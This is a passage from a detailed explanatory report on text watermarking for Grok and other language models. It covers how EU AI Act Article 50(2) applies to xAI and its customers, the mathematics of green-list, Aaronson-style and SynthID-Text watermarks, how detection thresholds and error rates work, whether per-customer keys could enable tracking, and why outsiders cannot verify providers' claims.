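There is a good argument that the Act doesn't apply to this firm, because it offers no AI system in Europe. The Commission's allowance for output that reaches the EU unforeseeably should cover a page about gutter repairs in Denver that a Dutch reader happens to find. The firm has few obligations under American law either. Barnes & Thornburg know of no general federal duty to disclose that AI wrote ordinary content. But deception is still illegal, and a federal rule against fake reviews covers AI-written reviews attributed to people who don't exist, with penalties of up to roughly $50,000 per violation.

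The confirmation doesn't fit this firm's situation well. Article 50(2) has no exception for customers in Colorado, and the firm argues instead that the Act doesn't apply to it at all. If xAI means only the exceptions listed in the Act, the administrator can't truthfully confirm that one applies to newly written marketing copy. If xAI also accepts customers who are outside the Act, customers in most of the world can opt out, and the worldwide default is much weaker than it looks.

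The firm may also be wrong about who reads its text, because it doesn't necessarily know its customers' customers. If it writes for a ski resort that advertises to German tourists, people in the EU will foreseeably read Grok's text, and the firm could fall under the Act. Its duty to label the text would probably remain small, since Barnes & Thornburg note that ordinary marketing is not automatically a matter of public interest. A newsletter about avalanche safety or a health risk might count as one.

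Even if the firm has no obligation under the Act, xAI might. If the Grok API counts as xAI's own system, xAI has put it on the EU market and has to mark what it generates. On a strict reading, that includes the Denver firm's text, and xAI would have to mark it even if the firm agreed to an opt-out. OpenAI evidently reads the law less strictly, because it limits ChatGPT's watermark to the EU. If OpenAI is right, xAI could switch the watermark off for American customers without asking them to confirm that an exception applies.

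## How a watermark is written into the choice of words

xAI describes its watermark only as a slight influence on which tokens Grok chooses. Several published methods fit that description, although they work quite differently. By early December 2026 xAI had apparently still not named its algorithm, so Grok may use one of these methods, a modified version or something of xAI's own.

The published methods all begin by changing how the sampler gets its random numbers. Ordinary sampling uses fresh random numbers for every token and then discards them. A watermarking sampler calculates its numbers from the key and the last few tokens, using a pseudorandom function, a procedure whose results look random but are always the same for the same input. Those tokens stay in the text, so anyone with the key can recalculate the numbers later. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*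 (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Google's SynthID-Text watermark, used the last four tokens.

In "It was getting dark, so they ... the walk home," the sampler would combine the key with "dark", the comma, "so" and "they". If the model has to choose between "started" and "began" again two paragraphs later, the preceding tokens will probably be different, so the numbers will differ and may favour the other word. If the numbers depended only on the key, they would favour the same words everywhere, and readers might eventually notice that Grok overuses them.

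The sampler applies the watermark after the network has computed its probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that the watermark on some older Claude models may be unreliable if a customer changes the temperature or two related settings. These settings can interfere with the watermark because they control how readily the sampler picks unlikely tokens.

### Green lists

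*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that splits the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list" before each token, based on the previous token. In the strictest version, the model may only choose green tokens, which makes the watermark easy to detect but damages the text. For example, "Barack" is almost always followed by "Obama", but the model can't write "Obama" when it is on the red list.

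Their softer version allows red tokens but gives green ones a bonus, δ (delta). The sampler adds δ to the raw score of every green token before it converts the scores into probabilities. This has the same effect as multiplying each green token's probability by $e^{\delta}$ and then rescaling all the probabilities so that they add up to one. If a token has ordinary probability $p$, and all the green tokens together have probability $\Gamma$, the new probability is

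$$\hat p = \frac{p\,e^{\delta}}{1-\Gamma+\Gamma e^{\delta}} \ \text{ for a green token}, \qquad \hat p = \frac{p}{1-\Gamma+\Gamma e^{\delta}} \ \text{ for a red one.}$$

Suppose "began" is green and "started" is red, each has probability one half, and δ is 1. Since $e^1$ is about 2.718, the probability of "began" rises to 1.359 / (0.5 + 1.359), or about 73%, and that of "started" falls to 27%. With δ = 2, the probability of "began" would rise to 88%.

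If both words land on the same list, they keep their 50%. This happens about half the time when each list holds half the vocabulary. Over many choices like this one, with δ = 1, about 62% of the chosen words would therefore be green, compared with 50% in unmarked text. In one experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues used δ = 2 and found an average of 159.5 green tokens in texts of 200 tokens, compared with the 100 expected by chance.

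Real models usually have more than two plausible words to choose from, but the bonus works the same way. *Optimizing watermarks for large language models* (2023) gives a formula for how much the green tokens' combined probability rises:

$$\Delta = \frac{\Gamma(1-\Gamma)(e^{\delta}-1)}{1-\Gamma+\Gamma e^{\delta}} .$$

A bonus of δ = 1 raises the total probability of the green tokens by 23 percentage points if it starts at 50%, but by only 1.7 points if it starts at 1%. The bonus therefore has the most effect when green tokens and other tokens are both likely.

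One variant keeps the same green list for the whole text, so editing one word doesn't change which list applies to the next (*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, 2024). But a fixed list is easier to reverse-engineer, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026). Someone who collects enough marked text can look for words that appear too often.

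### Keyed random numbers

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist spending a year at OpenAI, had already proposed another approach in his November 2022 talk, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. His method leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and replaces only the random numbers the sampler uses. The OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner had built a working prototype by then.

In Aaronson's method, the key and the preceding tokens give every candidate token $i$ a number $u_i$ between 0 and 1. If the model gives that token probability $p_i$, its score is

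$$u_i^{1/p_i},$$

and the sampler picks the token with the highest score. When "started" and "began" each have probability one half, the sampler squares both numbers, so the word with the larger number wins. If "began" gets 0.62 and "started" gets 0.35, their scores are about 0.38 and 0.12, and the model writes "began".

The exponent matters when the words are not equally likely. Suppose one word has probability 0.9 and gets the number 0.5, and another has probability 0.1 and gets 0.9. The likelier word scores about 0.46. The other scores $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, so the likelier word is chosen even though its number is smaller. The other word would be chosen only if its number were above about 0.93.

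This handicap is exactly large enough to preserve the model's probabilities. Token $i$ scores below some value $x$ when $u_i$ is below $x^{p_i}$, which happens with probability $x^{p_i}$. To win with a score of $x$, it needs every other token to score below $x$. The other tokens' probabilities add up to $1-p_i$, so the chance of that is $x^{1-p_i}$. The density of token $i$'s own score is $p_i x^{p_i-1}$, and its overall chance of winning is

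$$\int_0^1 p_i\,x^{p_i-1}\,x^{1-p_i}\,dx = \int_0^1 p_i\,dx = p_i .$$

A word with probability 0.1 therefore wins 10% of the time, averaged over all the numbers the key could produce.

*Watermarking in vLLM* (Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz, 2026) describes a version of this method for vLLM, open-source software that runs language models on servers. The sampler picks the token with the largest value of $\log p_i - \log(-\log u_i)$, which is always the same token that Aaronson's formula picks. In the paper's example, the model gives "table" a probability of 18%, "mat" 57% and "chair" 25%, and 20,000 draws come close to those shares. vLLM's standard sampler already used this rule with ordinary random numbers, so the main change was to calculate the numbers from a key.

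The watermark is in the numbers that belong to the chosen words. In unmarked text, these numbers average one half, because the writer chose the words without regard to the key. In marked text they tend to be larger, because a large number makes the model more likely to choose a word. If the model chose a word that had probability $p$, its number averages $1/(1+p)$. For "began", which had a probability of 50%, the average is two thirds.

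Anthropic compares the principle to a game of Monopoly in which the players read their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game is no different for the players, but someone who knows the digits can recognise them in a list of the moves afterwards. A loaded die would be a better comparison for green lists, which do change the odds.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google's SynthID-Text, as Dathathri and colleagues explain, first draws several candidate tokens from the model's normal distribution, and the same token may come up more than once. It pairs the candidates at random and uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each one a score of 0 or 1. The higher score wins each match, with ties broken at random. The winners then meet in further rounds, with new scores each time, until one token is left. That token becomes the next one in the text.

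Suppose there is only one round, with two candidates, and the key gives "began" a 1 and "started" a 0. If each draw is equally likely to produce either word, the sampler draws "started" twice with probability 25%. "Began" wins in every other case, so its probability rises from 50% to 75%.

The key could have produced other scores. If "started" gets the 1 instead, "began" wins only 25% of the time. If both words get 0 or both get 1, "began" wins 50% of the time. The four combinations are equally likely, so "began" wins 50% of the time on average (the mean of 75%, 25%, 50% and 50%). The scores therefore favour "began" in some contexts and "started" in others, but neither word gains overall.

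This also holds when the words are not equally likely. If $p$ is a token's probability, $g$ is its score, and $q$ is the combined probability of all tokens with a score of 1, then one round changes the token's probability to

$$p\,(1 + g - q).$$

Both $g$ and $q$ average one half over all possible scores, so they cancel out and leave $p$.

More rounds make the watermark stronger, but each adds less than the one before. A second favourable round raises "began" from 75% to about 94%, a gain of 19 points, compared with 25 from the first. Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that size would need $2^{30}$ candidates, more than a billion, for every token, so practical software has to calculate the resulting probabilities directly.

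Large services often use two models to save time, which complicates watermarking. With this method, called speculative sampling, a small model proposes the next few tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Dathathri and colleagues offer two ways to combine it with a watermark. One keeps the watermark at full strength but may slow the service down, while the other keeps the speed but may weaken the watermark. If xAI uses speculative sampling for Grok, it has to make a similar choice.

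### Distortion-based and distortion-free designs

Nemecek and colleagues divide watermarks into distortion-based designs, which change the next-token distribution, and distortion-free designs, which change only the randomness used to sample from it. Green lists are distortion-based and Aaronson's method is distortion-free. SynthID-Text is distortion-free with two candidates in each match and distortion-based with more.

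A green list distorts the average probabilities when one of two words is less likely than the other. When "began" and "started" are equally likely, the list favours each equally often, so each still averages 50%. The figures below assume a choice between two words, a green list with δ = 1 that contains half the vocabulary, and a single tournament round with two candidates. "Favoured" means that the key favours this word over the other.

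| Ordinary probability of the word | Green list, when favoured | Green list, on average | Tournament, when favoured | Tournament, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 10% | 23% | 11.8% | 19% | 10% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1% |

Green lists make unlikely words somewhat more common overall, because such a word gains more when the key favours it than it loses when the key favours the other word. In the tournament, these gains and losses cancel exactly. With three candidates in each match they would not cancel, and the 10% word would average 11.8%, about the same as with the green list. But the third candidate would also strengthen the watermark, raising a favoured word from 50% to 87.5% in a single round.

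Green lists don't have to distort the distribution. *BiMark* (2025) presents a version that flips a coin to decide which of the two lists to favour, and adjusts the probabilities so that they are unbiased on average.

A distortion-free watermark can still change what Grok writes in a particular reply. A customer may receive "began" where the unmarked model would have written "started". But without the key, nobody should be able to find a general preference for either word. Judging how much this matters to readers in practice requires measurements of text quality.

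The guarantee also comes in different strengths, and the weakest, according to Dathathri and colleagues, covers only one token at a time. That is not enough for a whole reply, because the same four tokens may occur twice and produce the same scores both times. A phrase that happens to score well under the key could then recur too often. To avoid this, SynthID-Text can skip the watermark when a context repeats and choose the next token with ordinary randomness.

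xAI's description of a slight influence might seem to imply a distortion-based design, but it could fit either kind. Anthropic uses the word "nudge" for Claude's watermark, even though it says that only the source of the randomness changes. To tell which kind Grok uses, outsiders would need either xAI's algorithm or a careful comparison of many marked and unmarked replies. Customers could in principle collect both, because administrators can switch the watermark off.

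### Why repeated answers become more alike

A distortion-free watermark preserves the model's word probabilities on average over many keys or contexts. If a customer sends the same prompt ten times, all ten replies use the same key and start from the same context. This can make the replies more alike than they would be without the watermark, even though each one looks normal by itself.

Suppose the model writes ten replies, and in each one it must choose between "started" and "began" after the same preceding words. Without a watermark, "began" would appear about five times. A green list with δ = 1 would produce it about seven times if it were the only green word of the two. Under Aaronson's rule, all ten replies would contain the same word, because the key and the context determine every number the rule uses. In principle, the entire replies would be identical.

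This would be a nuisance for the furniture shop in Ghent if it asked Grok for ten versions of a product description to choose from. It would matter less to a company that asks a different question each time.

SynthID-Text keeps somewhat more variety because the sampler still draws its candidates at random. It preserved more diversity than the other methods Dathathri and colleagues tested, but their usual configuration still makes replies more similar to one another. They could have chosen a stronger guarantee that covers several replies together, but this can make the watermark harder to detect and requires more computation.

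Using more keys is another way to restore variety. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French AI company Mistral on 2 December 2026, describes a version of Aaronson's method with several sets of keys. The sampler secretly picks one set for each request, so a repeated prompt can produce different replies. Mistral tested up to 64 sets. A detector without a record of which set was used has to allow for all of them, and each additional set adds another chance of a coincidental match. Mistral can also mix the keyed numbers with ordinary random ones, which adds variety but makes the watermark slightly harder to detect.

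It is unknown whether xAI uses one key or many. A customer could look for signs of a fixed key by sending the same prompt repeatedly with the watermark on and then with it off. If the marked replies were much more alike than the unmarked ones, this would suggest a fixed key and a method like Aaronson's. If both sets were equally varied, the test would prove little, because xAI could be using many keys or a weak watermark.

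### Why predictable text carries little watermark

None of these methods can leave much of a mark where the next word is almost certain, such as "Mathematica" after "Principia". If "Mathematica" has a probability of 99% and a wrong word has the remaining 1%, a green list with δ = 1 raises the wrong word only to 2.7% when the key favours it, and one tournament round raises it to 2%. Under Aaronson's rule, the number assigned to "Mathematica" averages 0.503 when the model chooses it, barely above the 0.5 expected in unmarked text.

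A larger bonus could watermark the title only by making it wrong. With a bonus of δ = 10, the wrong word would appear more than 99% of the time whenever it was green and "Mathematica" was red. Aaronson's method has no bonus to increase, since it always keeps to the model's probabilities.

Predictable text also creates a problem that a better algorithm couldn't solve. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", which a person and a model would both complete in the same way, so no one can tell from the words alone which of them wrote it. Their detector tended to miss texts in which the model had reproduced memorised human writing.

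A company may also deliberately switch the watermark off where entropy is low. Nemecek and colleagues list the thresholds for doing so among the details that outsiders can't inspect. If xAI does this with Grok, the `x-watermark` header would not show these gaps.

The amount of choice also depends on the model. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain about the next token, and that training on human feedback can reduce entropy further. So if xAI applies the same watermark to all seven Grok models, it may be weaker in some of them, even on the same question. At a temperature of zero, the sampler always takes the most likely token, so Aaronson's method has no random choice to replace. A green list could still change the result if the two most likely tokens had nearly equal probabilities and only the second was green.

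### Watermarks that carry a message

The green-list method is a "zero-bit" watermark, in the terminology of *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, meaning that its pattern carries no message. The basic versions of Aaronson's method and SynthID-Text are also zero-bit. Anthropic says that Claude's watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, an organisation or a chat.

Lecture slides from UC San Diego list "multi-bit" watermarks, which carry a message, as a separate group. A simple one could use two lists of words, favouring list A to write a 0 and list B to write a 1. A detector could then recover the digit by checking which list's words appear more often in the text.

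A watermark that carries a longer message needs a longer text. A message of 20 binary digits could give each of about a million customers a unique number, but a 400-token reply would have only 20 tokens for each digit, and some of those would be too predictable to help. A watermark that only has to show that the text came from Grok can use all 400 tokens as evidence.

A company could also identify customers without putting a message in the text. It could give each customer a different key, then test a passage with every key to see which one matched. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no outside test could distinguish this from all customers sharing a key. Using several keys is not in itself evidence of tracking, since Mistral does so to keep replies varied. To rule out tracking, an auditor would have to see how the company assigns its keys.

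xAI already checks each team's watermark setting when a request arrives, so it could select a separate key for the team at the same time. There is no evidence that it does this, and the European Commission's position against marks that identify the requester gives it a legal reason not to.

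## How the mark is detected and by whom

To test a passage for a green-list watermark, a detector first splits it into tokens. For each token, it uses the key and the preceding token to reconstruct the green list the sampler would have used, then records whether the token is on that list. This requires the key and the rule for splitting text into tokens, but not the prompt or, usually, the language model.

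Someone who writes without the key picks green words only by chance. If the green list holds half the vocabulary, about half of that person's tokens will be green. The detector's score, called z, measures how far the count exceeds what chance would give:

$$z = \frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}} .$$

Here $G$ is the number of green tokens, $T$ is the total number of tokens, and $\gamma$ is the share of green tokens expected by chance. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation in the count.

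If 65% of the tokens in a 200-token product description are green and $\gamma$ is one half, the text has 130 green tokens, where chance would give about 100. The typical chance variation is about 7, so z is about 4.2, and fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high. A 50-token excerpt with the same 65% has a z of about 2.1, which roughly one unmarked text in 60 would reach. At a constant share of green tokens, doubling the score takes four times as much text. The texts in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiment, which averaged 159.5 green tokens in 200, would score about 8.4.

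Detectors for other watermarks add up different quantities in the same way. For SynthID-Text, the simplest detector averages the 0-or-1 scores that the key gives to the chosen tokens, and this average is about one half in unmarked text. For Aaronson's method, a detector can add up $-\ln(1-u)$ for every token, where $u$ is the number the key assigned to it. The average per token is 1 in unmarked text and 1.5 where the model chose between two equally likely words. Real text never has that much freedom at every token, but a 200-token text that did would total about 300 instead of 200. Dividing the difference by the typical chance variation of about 14 gives a score of about 7. A green list with δ = 1 would score about 3.3 on the same choices.

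### Thresholds and uncertain results

Whoever runs the detector has to choose the score above which a text counts as marked. This threshold sets the false-positive rate. In theory, 1% of unmarked texts score above 2.33, and about one in 30,000 scores above 4.

With a stricter threshold, the detector also misses more marked text. Suppose a watermark gives every token a 65% chance of being green. With a threshold of 2.33, the detector catches about 98% of 200-token marked texts but only 39% of 50-token ones. With a threshold of 4, it catches 59% of the longer texts and 2% of the shorter ones.

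These figures treat tokens as independent coin tosses, but tokens in real prose aren't independent. A furniture description may contain "solid oak" eight times. If "oak" is green after "solid", a detector that scores every occurrence counts one coincidence as eight pieces of evidence. Counting each repeated pair only once avoids this.

Even then, the theoretical false-positive rate can be too low. Li-Chen and Kim (2026), in *ChainMark*, tested their own watermark with a similar z-score. A threshold that should have given a false-positive rate of 1% gave 1.7% to 2.0% on real text, because the words in ordinary language aren't spread evenly across the groups the key sorts them into. Setting the threshold from the scores of a collection of unmarked texts lowered the rate to 1.17%. A company's stated false-positive rate is therefore much more credible if the company has checked it on writing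 like the texts people will submit.

The AI Act sets no maximum false-positive rate. Li-Chen and Kim propose that a regulator choose one, along with a minimum text length and the share of tokens to mark, and they give a formula that turns these three numbers into a setting for their watermark. For texts of at least 50 tokens, with a quarter of the tokens marked and a 1% false-positive rate, the formula gives nine vocabulary groups. A regulator could use the formula to see what its requirements would demand of providers. Under the present rules, a provider can call its text detectable without stating the minimum text length or error rate it assumes.

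Some detectors have two thresholds and return a third result, "uncertain", for scores between them. Google's released detector for SynthID-Text works this way, as Nemecek and colleagues describe. If the thresholds were 1 and 4, the 200-token description above would count as watermarked and the 50-token excerpt as uncertain. That seems right for the excerpt, since a score of 2.1 is some evidence of a watermark but not enough to act on.

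Mistral's detector instead returns a p-value, the probability that an unmarked text would score at least as high. This preserves more information, but readers easily misunderstand it. A p-value of 1% doesn't mean the text has a 99% chance of carrying the watermark.

### How often a flagged text carries the watermark

The chance that a flagged text carries the watermark depends on how common watermarked text is among the texts tested. Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on two open models and measured a true-positive rate of 39% for 200 tokens of prose, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose a publisher runs a detector with these rates on 10,000 passages of that length, and 1,000 of them carry the watermark. The detector flags 390 of those and 90 of the 9,000 unmarked passages. Of the 480 flagged passages, 81% carry the watermark.

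If only 100 of the 10,000 passages carry the watermark, the detector flags 39 of them and 99 of the 9,900 others, so only 28% of the flagged passages carry it. The detector's error rates are the same as before, but far more of the passages are unmarked.

If a share $\pi$ of the tested texts carry the watermark, $t$ is the true-positive rate and $f$ is the false-positive rate, the probability that a flagged text carries it is

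$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f} .$$

Two companies have published better detection rates. Rijo (2026) writes in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI reports catching about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology at a target false-positive rate of 1%. Mistral reports 91% to 95% for 256-token texts at a target of 0.1%. The table applies the formula to all three results, using Mistral's lower figure. Because the tests used different texts, the table compares error rates but doesn't rank the watermarks.

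| Share of tested texts with the watermark | 39% caught, 1% false positives | 80% caught, 1% false positives | 91% caught, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 28% | 45% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 7% | 48% |

When watermarked text is rare, reducing false positives helps much more than catching more of the watermarked text. Even a small increase in false positives makes a detector's flags much less reliable. If the first detector's real false-positive rate were 2%, the share of flagged texts that are watermarked would fall from 28% to 16%.

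How far a hit from a Grok detector can be trusted depends on the share of text that carries Grok's watermark, which is much smaller than the share written by AI. A teacher may suspect that half the class used a chatbot, but most of those pupils probably used ChatGPT or another company's product, and xAI may not mark text from its own chatbot at all. If one essay in 100 carried Grok's watermark, a hit from a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would be poor grounds for accusing anyone. A university that checked 50,000 unmarked essays a year at that rate would wrongly flag about 500.

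A detector too weak for a teacher to judge one essay can be good enough for a regulator to check a company's compliance, because the regulator can test many texts from one source. Suppose an authority collects 20 long replies from the Lyon travel agency's chatbot to see whether they are watermarked. If the agency has left the watermark on, a detector with a 39% true-positive rate should flag about eight of them, and the chance that it misses all 20 is about one in 20,000. If the agency has switched the watermark off, the detector will probably flag none.

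### What a hit and a miss prove

A true hit shows that the watermarked model chose much of the wording, but not that it supplied the ideas or that the statements are accurate. Anthropic acknowledges that its detector can't distinguish a text Claude wrote from one Claude heavily edited, and a Grok detector would have the same limitation. Somebody may also have changed the text after the model returned it.

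Translation is the clearest case where a detection could mislead. If a Polish novelist has Grok translate a chapter into English, Grok chooses every English word, so the translation can carry a strong watermark. The law doesn't require a mark here, but xAI adds one unless the team has opted out. A detector would correctly find Grok's watermark, even though a person wrote the chapter.

Proofreading leaves much less evidence. Suppose a job applicant writes a 200-token letter and Grok changes ten tokens. If 65% of the new tokens are green, the letter has on average 101.5 green tokens instead of 100. With a threshold meant to give 1% false positives, the letter's chance of being flagged rises only to about 1.7%. If Grok rewrites half the letter, the average is 115 and the chance of being flagged is about 41%, so two applicants who had the same help could easily get different results.

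The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) points out that the Act exempts grammar correction, which also produces almost no text that could carry the watermark. This overlap ends with heavier editing, where a person may still have written most of the text. Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for such mixed text. A detector's stated false-positive rate doesn't cover it, because that rate is calculated for text with no watermark at all.

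Failing to find the watermark proves even less than finding it. AI-generated text may go undetected because it is too short or too predictable, because someone reworded it, or because it came from another company's model. If one text in ten carries the watermark and the detector catches 39% of those, a negative result lowers the probability that a text is watermarked only from 10% to about 6%.

A failure to detect the watermark is also harder to interpret for Grok than for Claude, because a Grok customer may have switched the watermark off. So it doesn't prove that someone accused of using Grok didn't use it, or that a customer broke the law, since the customer may have had a valid exception.

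Hamamoto advises companies never to let a detector alone decide a hiring, academic or legal matter. He recommends that they record which model they used, when and with what prompt, and treat the watermark as a backup. With such a record, the Ghent furniture shop could answer most questions about a product description better than it could with a detector. But the record doesn't help a stranger who finds the text elsewhere, and the Act's rule on detection is meant to help such people.

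### Who can use xAI's detector

Outsiders have to apply to xAI for access to its detector. It is unclear which applicants xAI accepts, what it lets them do with the results and how often the detector is wrong.

Who can use the detector matters most for the law. Article 50(2) doesn't list the people who must be able to detect AI-generated text, but the Commission's guidelines include people who may come across it, such as a shopper in Antwerp who reads the Ghent shop's description. If xAI accepts applications only from institutions, that shopper has no way to check the text, which is hard to reconcile with the guidelines. An application process would be easier to defend if xAI approved ordinary readers within minutes.

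xAI could argue that the public is well enough served if journalists, teachers and regulators can check texts on its behalf. Other companies also restrict access. Anthropic limits its preview to groups such as regulators, the media, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations, and considers this consistent with its commitments under the Transparency Code. xAI, which hasn't signed the Code, could point to such restrictions as evidence of accepted practice, but it would have to defend its own list.

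Anthropic also gives detector access to some business customers that need to check their own output. xAI's customers have the same need, because the response header doesn't show whether the watermark is detectable in the finished text. With access to xAI's detector, the agency in Lyon could test a sample of its replies each week and notice a fault before a regulator did.

Rijo reports that OpenAI keeps its text detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". An open detector also helps people remove the watermark, since they can keep changing a text until the detector no longer flags it. Li-Chen and Kim leave such an attacker out of their security analysis.

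xAI can't simply publish the key, at least if it uses one of the methods described above. In those methods, the same key writes the watermark and reads it, so anyone who had it could put Grok's mark on text of their own. Nemecek and colleagues mention designs with a public key that lets anyone check a text but doesn't let them forge the mark. If xAI used such a design, it would have less reason to make people apply.

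Some detectors also need the language model itself. Li-Chen and Kim give the example of methods that count only the tokens for which there were plausible alternatives, which requires recalculating the model's probabilities. If xAI uses such a method, an outside body couldn't run the detector on its own computers unless xAI also gave it the Grok model. Otherwise, people would have to send their texts to xAI. An employer who checked cover letters this way would be giving xAI the personal details of applicants who may never have dealt with the company.

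Before the Commission's guidelines appeared, Puccetti imagined telling readers about AI text more directly, through notices like the cookie banners on websites, though he accepted that these would burden users considerably. A detector that people must apply for spares readers those notices, but only those determined enough to apply will learn anything from the watermark.

Restricted access also gives the provider a great deal of power. The Next Web reports that when Anthropic introduced its watermark, the investor Bill Gurley objected that the only company able to read the mark becomes "judge, jury, and prosecutor". If a magazine with access to xAI's detector rejects a freelancer's article because the detector flagged it, the freelancer can't repeat the test without applying to xAI, and any second opinion would come from the same detector and threshold.

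### Whether the watermark could identify a customer

If xAI gave each team its own key, it could trace a text to a customer by testing the text against every key, even though the watermark carried no message. There is no evidence that xAI does this.

Testing a text against every team's key would be practical, even with a million teams. Trying many keys produces chance matches. With 1,000 keys and a 1% false-positive rate for each, an unmarked text would match about ten of them. To keep the overall risk at 1% with a million keys, xAI could allow each test a false-positive rate of only one in 100 million, which means a z-score threshold of about 5.6. A text with 65% green tokens reaches that score at around 350 tokens, or some 260 words, so one page could be enough to identify a single team.

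The result would identify a team rather than an individual. This would matter little to the Ghent shop, whose name is already on its website, but it could matter a great deal to an employee who used the company's Grok account to draft an anonymous complaint about the company.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected to Claude's watermark on grounds of "data retention and your right to private thoughts free of a digital trail", according to The Next Web. Retention is a separate issue, because a company can search stored replies whether or not it watermarks them. But a separate watermark key for each team would make text traceable for much longer, because xAI normally deletes replies within 30 days, while a watermark lasts as long as the text does. Everything a customer published would be traceable this way, even if the customer had paid for zero data retention.

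Nemecek and colleagues describe a stalemate in which neither users nor the company can prove their case, because no external test can show how the company assigns its keys.

Two customers could occasionally get good evidence that they share a watermark key, but they couldn't rule out tracking in general. Under Aaronson's method with one fixed key, the same prompt should produce the same reply every time. The customers could each send xAI an identical prompt many times and compare the replies. Getting the same reply every time would suggest a shared key, provided that replies varied once they switched the watermark off. xAI could still treat a third customer differently. If the replies varied even with the watermark on, the customers would learn nothing.

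### Why outsiders can't check the companies' claims

In September 2026, Nemecek and colleagues extended this argument from keys to almost everything in dispute about text watermarks. Users had objected that Claude's watermark makes text worse, identifies people, and is both easy to remove and impossible to escape. Anthropic had answered that the watermark doesn't change quality or identify anyone. Nemecek and colleagues argue that outsiders can't currently verify either side's account of the deployed system, and they consider this a more serious failure than watermarking itself.

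They sort the claims by what it would take to settle them. Anyone can check the output for hidden characters or extra tokens, and these checks supported Anthropic's account. Checking claims about quality or removal requires the company's cooperation, for example a detector that reports its score. Checking claims about key assignment requires an independent auditor with access to the company's systems, and no such auditor exists yet.

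Nemecek and colleagues think much of the public argument confuses a method with a product. They measured SynthID-Text on open models, as other researchers can, but their measurements don't show how strongly Anthropic applies its version or whether it switches the watermark off where the model has little choice of words. This caution applies even more to Grok, since xAI hasn't named its method.

Grok's opt-out would let a customer with a valid exception compare the model's text with and without the watermark, which Nemecek and colleagues couldn't do with Claude. Outsiders could then test the watermark's effect on quality without xAI's help, but the comparison wouldn't reveal the detector's error rates or how xAI assigns its keys.

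Nemecek and colleagues propose five remedies:

- Companies release matched texts with and without the watermark, and a detector that reports its score and the thresholds behind its verdicts.
- They disclose the method's settings, including any cutoff below which they leave predictable text unmarked and how much text falls below it.
- Accredited auditors inspect how companies manage their keys, and people can dispute a detector's result before someone other than the company.
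- Everyone tests watermarks under one protocol, with separate results for different languages and types of text.
- Providers offer a common way to submit a text and receive a score from each company's detector, with stated error rates.

A company could do the first two by itself. Nemecek and colleagues think neither would cost much, so they treat the absence of this evidence as the companies' choice. They also argue that disclosing the settings wouldn't help attackers, because the attacks that work don't depend on knowing them. The other three need institutions that no single provider can create. The Commission might be able to establish the shared protocol under Article 50(7), which lets it make common rules binding if the Transparency Code proves inadequate.

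The claim that nobody can verify key management holds for the public but is less certain for regulators. Authorities enforcing the Act can ask providers for information and access, so one could in principle examine xAI's keys without waiting for a profession of watermark auditors to develop. It would need staff with the expertise to assess them. Users would still have to trust the authority's word unless it published its findings.

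Since September, two companies have released some of the missing evidence. Rijo reports that OpenAI has published detection rates and plans to release its technology as open source. Mistral has described its method in detail and published computer-checked proofs of its guarantees. The proofs show that the mathematics is right, but they can't show whether Mistral's servers run exactly that method or who holds the keys. Even Mistral, the most open provider, has therefore not carried out the third remedy.

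## What the mark does to prose, code and structured output

Software often can't get past a wrong token the way a person can read past an odd word. A wrong token may stop a program from running, and a wrong digit in an order number may change another customer's order. Developers therefore have good reason to object to a watermark that interferes with the choice of tokens. *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (2026), a paper on watermarking code, gives the example of a green list that favours a full stop where the programming language doesn't allow one. If the bonus is large enough, the sampler picks the full stop and the code breaks.

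The objection applies to Grok because xAI marks structured outputs and tool-call arguments as well as ordinary text. Anthropic answers it for Claude by saying that the watermark only uses choices where either word would be equally good. But the sampler has only the model's probabilities, which measure uncertainty and not whether a choice matters. The model may split probability as evenly between refunding a customer €20 or €25 as between writing "started" or "began".

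The refund amount would depend on chance even without a watermark, though. A watermark does harm only if it makes the wrong amount more likely or makes the same mistake recur when the software retries.

### Tests on prose

Google ran by far the largest test, which it published in 2024 with the SynthID-Text method. It gave some Gemini users watermarked replies and others ordinary ones, nearly 20 million replies in all, and found no statistically significant difference in how often people clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. In a smaller study, raters who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either.

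Nemecek and colleagues point out that Google ran the live test itself, published only totals, and used the distortion-free configuration, which is designed to preserve quality. A thumbs-up is also a crude measure, because someone who asked for a recipe would probably not rate the answer differently over a slightly weaker sentence.

Their own experiment, from September 2026, is smaller but much easier to check. They ran the public version of SynthID-Text, also in its distortion-free configuration, on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times. The first two answers, one marked and one unmarked, used the same random seed, the number that starts the sampler's random sequence. The third was unmarked and used a different seed, so comparing the two unmarked answers shows how much difference to expect from chance alone.

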